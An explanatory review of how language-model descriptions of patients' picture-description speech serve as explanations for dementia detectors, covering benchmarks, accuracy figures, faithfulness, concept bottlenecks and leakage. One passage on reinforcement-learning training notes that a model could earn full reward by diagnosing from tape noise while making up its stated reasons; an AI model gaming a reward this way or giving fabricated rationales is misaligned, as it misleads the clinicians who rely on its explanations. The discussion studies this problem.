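# Language-model descriptions of patients' speech as explanations for dementia detectors

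## Detecting dementia from speech, and four questions about trusting an explanation

Dementia is a decline in memory, language and other mental abilities that is lasting and severe enough to interfere with daily life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease, which changes how people talk, often early on. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which are programs that take a recording or transcript of someone speaking and output a verdict or a probability of dementia. Many recent detectors include a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which can also follow instructions and write prose. The LLM describes or scores the person's speech, and the developers present that description as the reason for the verdict.

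Most of this work uses one task, in which the speaker describes a drawing of a kitchen where a boy is stealing cookies. Here is a short answer, invented for illustration:

> Okay. There's a boy up on the, uh, the thing, and he's getting cookies outta the jar. And it's gonna tip over. She wants one, she's got her hand up. And she's doing the dishes and the water's running all over the floor. (Pause of four seconds.) The boy's getting the cookies. I guess that's it.

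An LLM asked to assess that answer might write something like this, also invented:

> The speaker uses the vague term "the thing" for the stool and "she" for two different people without naming either, which suggests word-finding difficulty. After a long pause, the speaker repeats the main event. Forms such as "outta" and "gonna" indicate a decline in structural language. The speaker does not notice that the stool is about to fall. Word-finding difficulty and structural language are each rated 2 out of 3. The speech is consistent with Alzheimer's disease.

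The invented paragraph's format is realistic. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs score transcripts from 0 ("normal") to 3 ("severe") on seven clinical properties and support each score with quotations. Each number is a feature score, and the property it is supposed to measure is a construct. The invented paragraph sounds like something a speech therapist might write, but it contains an outright error that a reader who skims the transcript will probably miss.

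### What Alzheimer's disease does to speech

People with the disease typically have trouble finding words. They may say "thing" when they can't retrieve "stool", or "she" without making clear who that is. They also repeat themselves, pause for longer, and leave out things that a healthy speaker would mention.

Some of the firmest evidence comes from a small study, *Connected speech as a marker of disease progression in autopsy-proven Alzheimer's disease* (Ahmed, Haigh and colleagues, 2013). Most research has to rely on a doctor's diagnosis, which can be wrong, but a post-mortem examination had confirmed the disease in all 15 of this study's patients. The researchers analysed recordings made 6 to 18 months before the diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease, when the patients had only mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that leaves a person largely independent. Eleven of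 the 15 already had impairments in grammar and content, while only four made more fluency errors, such as false starts. A fifth of the abnormalities had disappeared by the time the same patient met the criteria for Alzheimer's disease. In nine patients whom the researchers could follow into moderate dementia, pronouns became more frequent and the number of relevant things mentioned fell.

Separate evidence supports repetition as a marker. *Predicting probable Alzheimer's disease using linguistic deficits and biomarkers* describes a comparison of 60 patients with 61 healthy speakers in which word-finding difficulties, immediate repetitions and self-corrections all differed between the groups. In a follow-up analysis, repetitions and self-corrections still helped to tell the groups apart, but word-finding difficulties did not. For pauses, the review *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards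 Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* describes a study of 15 people with MCI and 15 controls. It found that the MCI group did not pause more often overall, but their pauses between phrases were longer and more frequent.

These are all differences of degree between groups. Healthy people also say "thing," and they lose track of their pronouns when bored or nervous. So even an accurate list of such signs in one person's speech is weak evidence until someone has shown how common they are in healthy people of the same age and background.

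### Screening, diagnosis and the case for speech

A screening test separates people in a large group who should be examined more closely from those who probably don't need to be, while a diagnosis establishes what is wrong with one person. Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease can involve brain scans and tests of blood or spinal fluid. In *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025) describe those methods as too invasive and expensive for screening whole populations. They propose using their own speech detector for triage, with its results sorted into low, medium and high risk.

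*Optimizing the diagnosis and management of dementia within primary care* covers three primary care samples in which between half and two-thirds of dementia cases had no diagnosis. The usual short test is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a set of questions and small tasks scored from 0 to 30, with higher scores for better performance. It takes 4 to 15 minutes, while describing a picture takes about three. The main advantage of using speech, though, is that a phone can record it at home, repeatedly, with no clinician in the room.

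The MMSE also separates MCI from dementia imperfectly. Lima and colleagues treat scores from 21 to 26 as MCI, while Ahmed and colleagues treat 21 to 24 as mild Alzheimer's disease, so someone who scores 22 could be given either label. The two conditions differ in how well the person manages daily life, and a picture description contains little information about that.

### The Cookie Theft picture and the recordings

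The Cookie Theft picture belongs to the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a standard test of language disorders. As *Spatio-Semantic Graphs From Picture Description* explains, the drawing shows a mother absently drying dishes while the sink overflows. Behind her, a boy on a wobbly stool takes cookies from a jar, and his sister holds out her hand for one. A common scoring scheme, which Ahmed and colleagues used, counts 23 items that make up a complete description: three people, two places, 11 objects and seven actions or attitudes, such as the mother's indifference to the children.

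In the current protocol of DementiaBank, the shared archive that holds most of these recordings, the examiner says, "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture." If the person stays silent for ten seconds or offers fewer than two utterances, the examiner prompts again. The task is easy to give but hard to do well because the speaker must scan the scene, find the words, put events in order and infer causes. In *Describing the cookie theft picture*, Cummings (2019) found that the problems in Alzheimer's descriptions are mostly pragmatic, meaning they concern the use of language in context more than grammar. Xu and colleagues took their seven constructs from Cummings's analysis.

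Nearly all the English-language detectors use data from the Pitt corpus. According to TalkBank, DementiaBank's parent archive, the corpus covers 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 with an unknown diagnosis. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh saw them once a year. *Beyond surface form* (2025) dates the recordings to 1983 to 1988. Many people came back, so there are more recordings than people. *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (2026) counts 306 recordings from patients and 243 from controls.

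When people are recorded at repeat visits, one person's recordings can end up in both the training and test data, and a detector can then score well by recognising the speaker. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, built the ADReSS benchmark partly to prevent this. It contains one recording from each of 156 people in the Pitt corpus, 78 patients and 78 controls, with the groups matched for age and sex. The training set has 108 speakers and the test set has 48, both split evenly between patients and controls. Luz and colleagues also removed steady background noise, evened out the volume and supplied manual transcripts.

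*Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (2021) introduced ADReSSo a year later. It provides audio without transcripts, so most researchers begin with automatic transcription, which makes mistakes. The diagnosis part of ADReSSo has 166 training recordings, 87 from patients and 79 from controls, and 71 test recordings. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) reports that the test recordings come from 35 patients and 36 controls, while Lima and colleagues report the reverse. The recordings also include the examiner's voice. Lima and colleagues found software for separating the two speakers unreliable and left the examiner's words in, after checking that this barely changed their word-based measures. An LLM that describes such a transcript could still attribute an examiner's prompt to the patient.

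Two features of these benchmarks limit what any explanation built on them can show. First, as Lima and colleagues point out, the ADReSSo diagnoses are clinical, without confirmation from brain scans or fluid tests, and probably include other kinds of dementia. Second, patients and controls differ widely in cognitive ability. In the ADReSS training set, the mean MMSE score is 17.0 for patients and 29.1 for controls, so that questionnaire would already separate most of them. A detector that does well on ADReSS has learned to tell established dementia from good health, but identifying people in between is harder and more valuable.

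### What the performance figures mean

The part of a detector that turns its input into a verdict is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Luz and colleagues published a simple one as a baseline. It used 34 language measures from the hand-made transcripts, such as sentence length and the variety of words. Their published rates work out to 15 of the 24 test patients flagged as patients and 21 of the 24 controls correctly cleared. The usual measures follow from those two counts:

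- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 36 of 48, or 75%.
- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of patients whom the detector catches: 15 of 24, or 62.5%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears: 21 of 24, or 87.5%.
- F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who really are patients (here 15 of 18, or 83%). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.71.

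Most classifiers output a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a positive result. That choice trades sensitivity against specificity. *Optimizing the diagnosis and management of dementia within primary care* reports a study of the MMSE in which a cut-off of 24 points identified every case of dementia but correctly ruled it out in only 46% of the people without it. Lowering the cut-off to 17 raised that figure to 93%, but the test then identified only 70% of cases. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a score more indicative of dementia than a randomly chosen healthy person does, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tortora, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *MMSE in primary care practice*, measured an AUC of 0.75 for the MMSE among 390 older adults,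 which is a modest standard for a speech detector to beat.

The ADReSS test set has only 48 people, so each person accounts for 2.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each control for 4.2 points of specificity. Xu and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on it with scores from the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they compare with 81.3% in earlier LLM-based work. That is a difference of two people, 41 correct verdicts against 39. A standard 95% confidence interval around 41 out of 48 runs from about 73% to 93%, which includes the accuracies of most detectors that researchers have compared on this benchmark. ADReSSo is only slightly finer, at 1.4 points per person. Studies also often reuse the same speakers. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 papers, six of which used the same 156 ADReSS speakers.

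Benchmark figures also make a screening tool look more reliable than it would be in practice, because half the speakers in the benchmark have dementia. The detector of Lima and colleagues had a sensitivity of 69.4% and a specificity of 83.3% on the ADReSSo test set. At those rates, about 81% of the people it flags would have dementia in a group that is half patients. If 1,000 people took the test and only 50 had dementia, it would flag about 35 of those 50 and about 159 healthy people, so more than four out of five alarms would be false. Performance can also drop on new speakers. When Lima and colleagues ran their detector unchanged on 22 residents of retirement homes, some of whom spoke Spanish, specificity fell to 52.5%. That figure is uncertain because only eight of the 22 counted as cognitively normal, but the drop is large.

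### Why clinicians want reasons, and what earlier detectors offered

With that many false alarms, someone has to decide which positive results to believe. Shankar and colleagues argue that clinicians who cannot see what a result is based on have trouble combining it with their other evidence or noticing when the detector is unreliable for a certain kind of patient. These clinicians also have little to tell the patient's family about the result.

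The earliest detectors were easy to explain because they used measures a doctor could interpret directly, such as how often a patient used pronouns. *Transformer-based deep neural network language models for Alzheimer's disease risk assessment* describes the first computational study in English, in which Bucks and colleagues interviewed 8 patients and 16 healthy people and computed how often each used nouns, pronouns, adjectives and verbs. Later researchers added hundreds of such measures, but using them all could lower accuracy. Luz and colleagues note that the accuracy of one well-known detector, built on 370 linguistic and acoustic features, fell from about 82% to 58.5% when its developers did not first select the best ones. Hand-crafted features can also be only loosely related to what clinicians care about. A pronoun rate is easy to compute, but a clinician cares more about whether a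 listener can tell who "she" is.

Neural networks learn their own features from raw text or sound, and these features are harder to interpret. Many detectors now start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or recording inside a model. The individual numbers have no readable meaning. Lima and colleagues compared a classifier using embeddings of 1,536 numbers with one using 100 readable language features. In validation, the first reached an AUC of 0.875 and the second reached 0.835. They chose the one with readable features and ranked those features using SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a share of the prediction. Calculations of this kind are called attributions.

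Researchers have also tried to explain neural detectors. In *Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models*, Karlekar, Niu and Bansal (2018) trained a network that was 91.1% accurate per utterance, not per person. They grouped the utterances that activated similar parts of the network and found clusters of short answers, requests for clarification and sentences opening with "oh" or "well". They also made heat maps of the words that most influenced each classification. The maps highlighted "uh", "um" and an opening "and" in a patient's sentence, and "the", "that" and "is" in a control's. These findings describe the network but are not much use in a consultation, because a doctor who learns that "the" counted as evidence against dementia still has to guess why.

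LLM descriptions seem to remove that difficulty, since they use clinical vocabulary and include quotations. Some systems also do without a transcript. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes audio as input and outputs a category and a rationale, meaning free text offered as the reason for a verdict. But fluent prose is easy to believe, and people can believe an explanation for several reasons.

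### Four questions about an explanation

In the invented example, the sentence about the stool is false, because the speaker did notice the danger ("it's gonna tip over"). The sentence therefore lacks *groundedness*. A description is grounded if its claims are true of the recording, which anyone with the recording can check. The remark about "the thing" is grounded.

So does the remark about "outta", since the speaker did use the word. The problem is the score of 2 out of 3 for structural language, which partly measures informal American speech. It therefore lacks some *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after. When Xu and colleagues showed Claude's assessments to eight speech-language pathologists, the reviewers complained that Claude had treated "outta" and "hafta" as signs of impairment and had inflated several scores as a result. Several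 also objected to the penalty for not mentioning the characters' thoughts and feelings, because the instruction only asks people to tell what they see. Settling disputes like these requires comparison with clinicians' ratings, other tests and the speech of healthy people, because the recording alone isn't enough.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the detector's verdict. Suppose the classifier receives only the two scores in the invented paragraph. The dubious structural-language score then did push the verdict towards Alzheimer's disease, so an explanation that cites it is faithful, even though the score is a poor measure. Now suppose the classifier also receives the sound directly, bypassing the description. Even if someone corrected every error in the paragraph, the verdict might still have come from the hiss on an old tape or some other hidden clue in the corpus.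 Checking the paragraph against the recording would not reveal this. An investigator has to know how the description connects to the verdict, then change something and see whether the verdict moves.

The literature uses the word "faithfulness" inconsistently. Cui and colleagues had clinicians rate "evidence faithfulness", meaning whether the recording supports the observations in an explanation. This is groundedness, and a high rating doesn't show what drove the classifier's decision.

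An explanation is *useful* if it helps a clinician decide correctly, which includes rejecting a wrong verdict. Suppose the speaker in the example is healthy and was just in a hurry to finish. A doctor who would have dismissed a bare "probable Alzheimer's disease" might take it seriously when it comes with quotations and scores. Another doctor might see "outta" listed as a symptom, conclude that the system is unreliable, and rightly ignore the verdict. The explanation would have helped the second doctor despite being bad, whether or not it was faithful. Finding out which reaction is more common requires comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation, both when the detector is right and when it is wrong.

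## How a written description is connected to the verdict

A detector's design can settle part of the faithfulness question without an experiment. If a program writes the description after computing its verdict, the description did not influence that verdict, however accurate it is. If the classifier receives only the description, anything in the patient's speech that affected the verdict must have done so through the description.

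The two most important properties of a design are whether changing the description could change the verdict on that patient, and whether there is a direct path, a route by which the audio or transcript reaches the classifier without passing through the description. The table covers five designs. A "yes" in the middle column means only that the description can influence the verdict, not that it does.

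| Design | Can the description change the verdict? | Is there a direct path? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier receives only the LLM's scores | Yes, through the scores | No |
| A classifier receives embeddings of the description and the transcript | Yes | Yes |
| An LLM writes a rationale and then an answer | Yes | Yes |
| One network produces a class and an explanation separately | No | Yes |
| An LLM puts a finished verdict into words | No | Yes |

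### A classifier that receives only scores

In the most transparent design, an LLM turns the transcript into a few named scores, and a simple classifier turns those into a verdict. Xu and colleagues pass their seven scores to XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to answer 38 yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether the speaker mentions the boy, and feeds the answers into a logistic regression.

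Logistic regression is easy to follow by hand. It multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results to a constant (the intercept), and converts the total, z, into a probability using the formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Take an invented detector with three scores from 0 to 3. The weights are 1.2 for missing content, 0.6 for unclear pronouns and 0.2 for grammar, and the intercept is −2.5. For a patient with scores of 2, 1 and 1:

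z = (1.2 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) − 2.5 = 0.7

That total gives a probability of 0.67, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict is dementia. Anyone with the weights can calculate how changing a score would affect the verdict. If a clinician hears on the recording that the patient did mention the overflowing sink and lowers the score for missing content to 1, the total falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, which reverses the verdict. Lowering the grammar score to 0 instead would lower the probability only to 0.62, so the verdict would still be dementia.

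In one of Peled-Cohen and colleagues' models, the question about disfluencies, such as hesitations and false starts, has a weight of 2.16. A "yes" answer therefore multiplies the odds of a dementia label by e^2.16, or about 8.7, if the other answers stay the same. But this model predicts whether a majority of three LLMs labeled the speaker as having dementia, so the weight shows how disfluencies relate to the LLMs' labels, not to the clinical diagnosis.

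Only the numbers can be inspected in this way. Xu and colleagues' LLM also supports each score with quotations and writes a summary, but XGBoost receives neither, so deleting them after the LLM has assigned the scores would not change the verdict.

### Dividing a verdict among the scores

XGBoost has no short list of weights to read, so Xu and colleagues use SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP starts from the classifier's average output and divides the difference between that average and this patient's output among the inputs:

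f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the output for this patient, φ₀ is the average output for a reference group, and each remaining φ is one input's share, which can be negative. To calculate an input's share, the method starts with every input unknown, fills in the patient's values one at a time, and measures how much the expected output changes when that input is added. It then averages that change over every possible order.

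When inputs interact, their order affects how much credit each one gets. For example, a tree might add one point only if missing content and unclear pronouns are both high. If neither is ever high in the reference group, whichever comes second gets the whole point, so averaging over both orders gives each half a point.

In the logistic regression above, the scores don't interact, so each score's share of z is its weight times the difference between the patient's score and the average score. If the averages in the reference group are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the starting value is −0.9 and the shares are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, the patient's z.

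The share SHAP assigns to each score depends on the comparison group. If everyone in the group had scored 2 for missing content, as the patient did, that score's share would be zero, although its weight would be the same. SHAP is calculated from the scores, so it cannot show whether 2 was the right score for the patient.

### Adding a direct path

Some developers give the classifier both the transcript and the description. In *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis*, Hsu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM describe each transcript's readability, fluency, richness of detail and use of relevant keywords. They converted the transcript and the description into embeddings of n numbers each, joined the two, and trained a small neural network on the resulting 2n numbers.

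The description can influence this network because it supplies half of the input, but the other half bypasses the description. Even the description's half is hard to correct. A clinician who changes one phrase may change hundreds of input numbers at once, and nobody can work out the effect on the verdict by reading the description.

A direct path can stop a correction from changing the invented detector's verdict. Suppose the detector also receives an embedding of the transcript, which raises this patient's total by 1.5 to 2.2 and the probability to 0.90. If the clinician makes the same correction to missing content, the probability falls only to 0.73, and the verdict doesn't change. The scores still have some influence, since setting all three to zero would lower the probability to 0.27. But if the direct path had added 3 points, setting them to zero would leave the probability at 0.62,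 and no correction to the description could change the verdict.

SHAP can show this if the analyst includes every input. If the direct path adds nothing on average, its share for this patient is 1.5, which is larger than any named score's share. A chart with only the three named scores would leave out the largest influence on the verdict.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that the direct path may carry the property someone is trying to correct. A transcript's embedding also reflects how much of the picture the speaker described. The clinician can change the score for missing content, but the embedding still contains whatever features the network learned to associate with missing content.

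*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes measuring reliance on such a path by replacing its contents with something that doesn't depend on the individual case, such as an average over the training data, and counting how often the verdict stays the same. This fraction is easy to understand, but it can miss the problem in the example. The patient's probability is 0.90 with the direct path and 0.67 without it, so the verdict is the same and the case counts as independent of the path, even though the path stopped the clinician's correction from changing the verdict. The estimate is also imprecise for small test sets. With the 48 test speakers in ADReSS, the statistical bound used in the paper allows an error of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

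A model with a readable classifier can still use a direct path that bypasses the written description. Debot and Marra describe a model in which one unlabelled number encodes the answer. A reader can follow the final calculation, but learns only that the answer came from that number. Simple classifiers can rely on the path more than complex ones do. For example, suppose a condition is present when exactly one of two signs is present. No weighted sum of the two signs can express that rule, so a linear classifier would need the path even though the signs contain all the necessary information.

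### A rationale written before the answer

An LLM produces text in small pieces (tokens), computing each one from everything that came before. When it writes a rationale first, the answer can therefore depend on the rationale. But the transcript or audio also comes before the answer, so the answer can depend directly on that too. For example, the model could infer the diagnosis from background noise in the audio and still write a rationale about the patient's use of pronouns.

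Training may do little to ensure that a model's written reasons are the basis for its diagnosis. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026) first gave a larger LLM the correct diagnoses and had it write rationales for them, called label-conditioned rationales. They then trained a smaller model to produce similar rationales, followed by a diagnosis, without being given the answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The reward depended on whether the diagnosis was correct and whether the output followed the required format. A model could therefore have earned the full reward by basing a correct diagnosis on tape noise and making up its reasons, as long as it followed the format.

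Wang and colleagues' final system averages the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, over both the prompt and the rationale. A small classifier makes its prediction from that average, without using the written answer. The rationale can still affect the prediction, but its contribution is mixed with those of the recording and transcript, and the average is no more readable than any other embedding.

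This design lets the rationale affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. Only experiments that alter the rationale or the recording can show which one the answer depends on.

### A class and an explanation from one network

Cui and colleagues use a single network with two outputs. After the network processes the recording and the instructions, one output computes the class from the hidden state at the last input token, and the other generates the explanation word by word. The network computes the class before it generates the first word of the explanation, so the text cannot cause the verdict. Switching off the text output after training would not change the verdicts.

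The description and the verdict affect each other during training. Cui and colleagues add the text-generation error to the classification error and adjust shared parts of the network to reduce the total, so learning to write explanations can change, and perhaps improve, how the network classifies. Any such change comes from the 1,393 explanations they created for their datasets, not from the paragraph a clinician reads about a particular patient. Those explanations were also created with the diagnosis already given, so the network learned what a justification for a known diagnosis looks like.

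Cui and colleagues describe explainability as integrated into the model's decision-making, which is a fair description of the training but not of an individual verdict. The explanation and the class come from the same network, so the explanation may well reflect some of the information behind the class, but nothing in the design forces the two to agree. Koh and colleagues make the same point about networks that predict concepts and a final answer side by side, where editing the concepts leaves the answer unchanged.

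### Words added to a finished verdict

An LLM can also receive a verdict from another program and explain it. Wang and colleagues used a similar approach to create training rationales. Their prompt gives the LLM the correct diagnosis and tells it to explain why that diagnosis is appropriate, without contradicting it or mentioning it in the explanation. If the prompt contained a detector's verdicts instead, the LLM would have no information about how the detector reached them, and it would look for evidence to support even the wrong ones.

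It would be better to give the LLM the detector's SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the verdict. If missing content had the largest share, then "missing content contributed most" is a faithful explanation, even though it was written too late to influence the verdict. This requires that the SHAP values are sound and that the LLM reports them without embellishment. The inputs must also have meanings that words can express, which excludes the individual numbers in an embedding.

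Researchers can instead search a trained network for clinical concepts. Koh and colleagues tried a similar search for bird attributes in networks trained only to predict a final answer, such as the species of a bird. Simple classifiers applied to the networks' internal values got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for networks that had learned the attributes directly. Even accurate classifiers would show only that the information is present in a network, not that the network uses it.

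### The case for a bottleneck

The scores-only design is an example of what Koh and colleagues call a concept bottleneck model. A first function, g, turns the input x into human-readable concepts, and a second, f, turns those concepts into the final answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). The best argument for such models is that they can be both accurate and correctable.

Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The typical error in grading arthritis was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than the 0.44 for a standard network. They also tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best bottleneck model named the wrong species 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

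Replacing just two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values reduced the grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bottleneck models were also somewhat less affected by misleading clues. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in testing, the standard network misclassified 63% of the images and the best bottleneck models misclassified 48%. This is encouraging for dementia detection, where old recordings may contain similar clues.

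Those results came under favourable conditions, however. The training data included human labels for every concept, and the corrections came from the same labels, which simulated a doctor who is never wrong. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections could make predictions worse. When training put too little weight on predicting the concepts accurately, the values labelled as concepts no longer represented them, and replacing those values with the true ones slightly increased the error.

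### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that the concept itself doesn't contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it and Y the correct answer, there is task leakage when

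I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The score carries more information about the diagnosis than the property it is named after does. A score can also leak information about other concepts, as when a grammar score reflects missing content.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, where they trained models on the knee X-rays with only one concept each. A model given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the grade together had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single number evidently encoded much more information than the concept it was named for. When they trained the two steps separately, the advantage largely disappeared.

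Most scores-only dementia detectors also separate the steps, because developers take an existing LLM and train only the classifier. That removes one cause of leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can still happen. They trained a network to estimate whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two probabilities. Because the true answer to both questions was always "no", the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first network gave slightly different probabilities for different digits, such as a 7 and an 8, and the second had learned to use those differences.

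Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that even if a model's tremor score predicts Parkinson's disease, tremor itself may not. Similarly, a "missing content" score that predicts dementia isn't evidence that patients leave out more content, unless someone has separately checked that the score measures missing content.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why leakage is hard to avoid. Training usually rewards each part of the bottleneck for predicting its concept, but not for leaving out other information. In the worst case, one part could encode the entire input and still predict its concept. Their remedy penalizes any information beyond the concept, but it needs labels for each concept and a network that the developer can retrain. Someone using a commercial LLM over the internet may have neither.

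### Inside the language model

LLM scores are usually whole numbers, which leave less room for hidden detail than probabilities do. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, in experiments with artificial data, rounding uninformative concepts to yes or no brought accuracy back to near chance. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about their digit images. In dementia detection, the verdict is itself a yes or no, so even a single score from 0 to 3 can carry the LLM's own guess at the diagnosis.

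Suppose that a patient's speech deserves a 1 on each of the invented detector's three scores, which gives a total of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38. But the LLM gets an overall impression of dementia, perhaps from a single odd remark, and raises every score to 2. The probability becomes 0.82. The weights are still readable, and SHAP would correctly attribute the largest share to missing content. Neither can show that the LLM's impression changed the verdict, because they explain how the scores lead to the verdict, not how the LLM got the scores from the speech.

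Xu and colleagues' prompt makes such an effect possible, because they told the LLM that the aim was to assess cognitive status and asked for all seven scores at once. Research on essay marking suggests that asking for the scores together matters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs mark 2,377 essays and looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression makes the marks for separate qualities more alike than they should be. Marks from the same request did show this effect, and asking for each mark separately halved it. Human markers show it too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the LLMs were worse than trained human markers. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality, and found that LLMs confused the criteria. Neither study involved patients'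 speech, so they give a reason to test dementia scores for this problem but don't show that the scores have it.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for leakage that starts with the concepts whose true values are least related to the answer. One simple classifier predicts the answer from the model's scores for those concepts alone, and another predicts it from the true values. If the model's scores work better, they are leaking information about the answer. For dementia, this test would require clinicians to score the same recordings. Leakage can also occur in models that don't use human concept labels. In image experiments, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from an existing AI model, much as these detectors do.

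### Whether leakage is always bad

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a strict bottleneck discards everything that isn't on the list. In a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, a strict model identified 48% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers identified 73%. The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training included examples in which true values replaced all the predicted concepts.

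The leaky model even used the named concepts in much the same way as the strict model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, while two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Since a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the right answer either, Espinosa Zarlenga sees little reason to choose it over the more accurate leaky model.

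That is a serious argument for dementia detection, because seven scores from a transcript leave out the sound of the voice, which might contain signs of disease. A developer could reasonably add a direct path from the voice to the verdict, tell clinicians that the scores are only part of the explanation, and train the detector to respond to corrections.

It is hard to know what other information leaks through. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, meaning clues that happen to match the answer in the training data, but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general. Developers of a dementia detector can't set it aside, because the extra information might be a tremor in the voice or the hiss of an old tape, and either could raise the detector's accuracy on test recordings from the same archive.

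## Classification experiments that use only a language model's scores

The accuracy of a classifier that receives only an LLM's scores measures how much diagnostic information remains when a whole transcript is reduced to a few numbers. Because of leakage, high accuracy wouldn't show that the scores measure what their names suggest. But if accuracy were poor, there would be little point in explaining the classifier's verdicts.

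### Seven scores from four language models

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test. The table lists their seven constructs and the average scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave to manual transcripts from the Pitt corpus, on a scale from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). The impaired group includes everyone without a "control" label, so some members have conditions milder than dementia.

| Construct | What it covers | Healthy speakers | Impaired speakers |
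|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency of information | Picking out the most important things in the picture | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Semantic categories | Using specific words ("boy" rather than "child") | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| Referential cohesion | Making clear who "he" and "she" are | 0.37 | 1.27 |
| Causal and temporal relations | Putting events in a logical order and linking them to causes | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| Mental state language | Inferring what the characters think, want and feel | 1.48 | 2.05 |
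| Structural language and speech | Accuracy and complexity of sounds, grammar and meaning | 1.11 | 1.96 |
| General cognition and perception | Taking in and organizing the picture without repetition | 0.94 | 1.96 |

The prompt describes the picture, defines the constructs, and asks for the scores, the quotations and a paragraph summarizing the problems. It ends with five worked examples, transcripts that Cummings had analysed in detail. Xu and colleagues turned Cummings's comments into scores, and a senior speech-language pathologist on the team reviewed them. Two of the five speakers were also in the ADReSS training set, so the researchers removed them from it before training the classifier.

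The researchers also removed most of the expert annotations from the transcripts. The original transcribers had marked grammatical errors and repetitions, and an LLM given those marks could have scored well just by counting them. The researchers kept only the marks for silent pauses, because nobody can infer a pause from the words alone.

Ten XGBoost models, each trained on a different 90% of the training speakers, then classified the 48 test speakers by vote. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

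| Scoring model | Accuracy | Patients caught (of 24) | Healthy speakers cleared (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 19 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 19 | 20 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 63% | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 11 | 17 |

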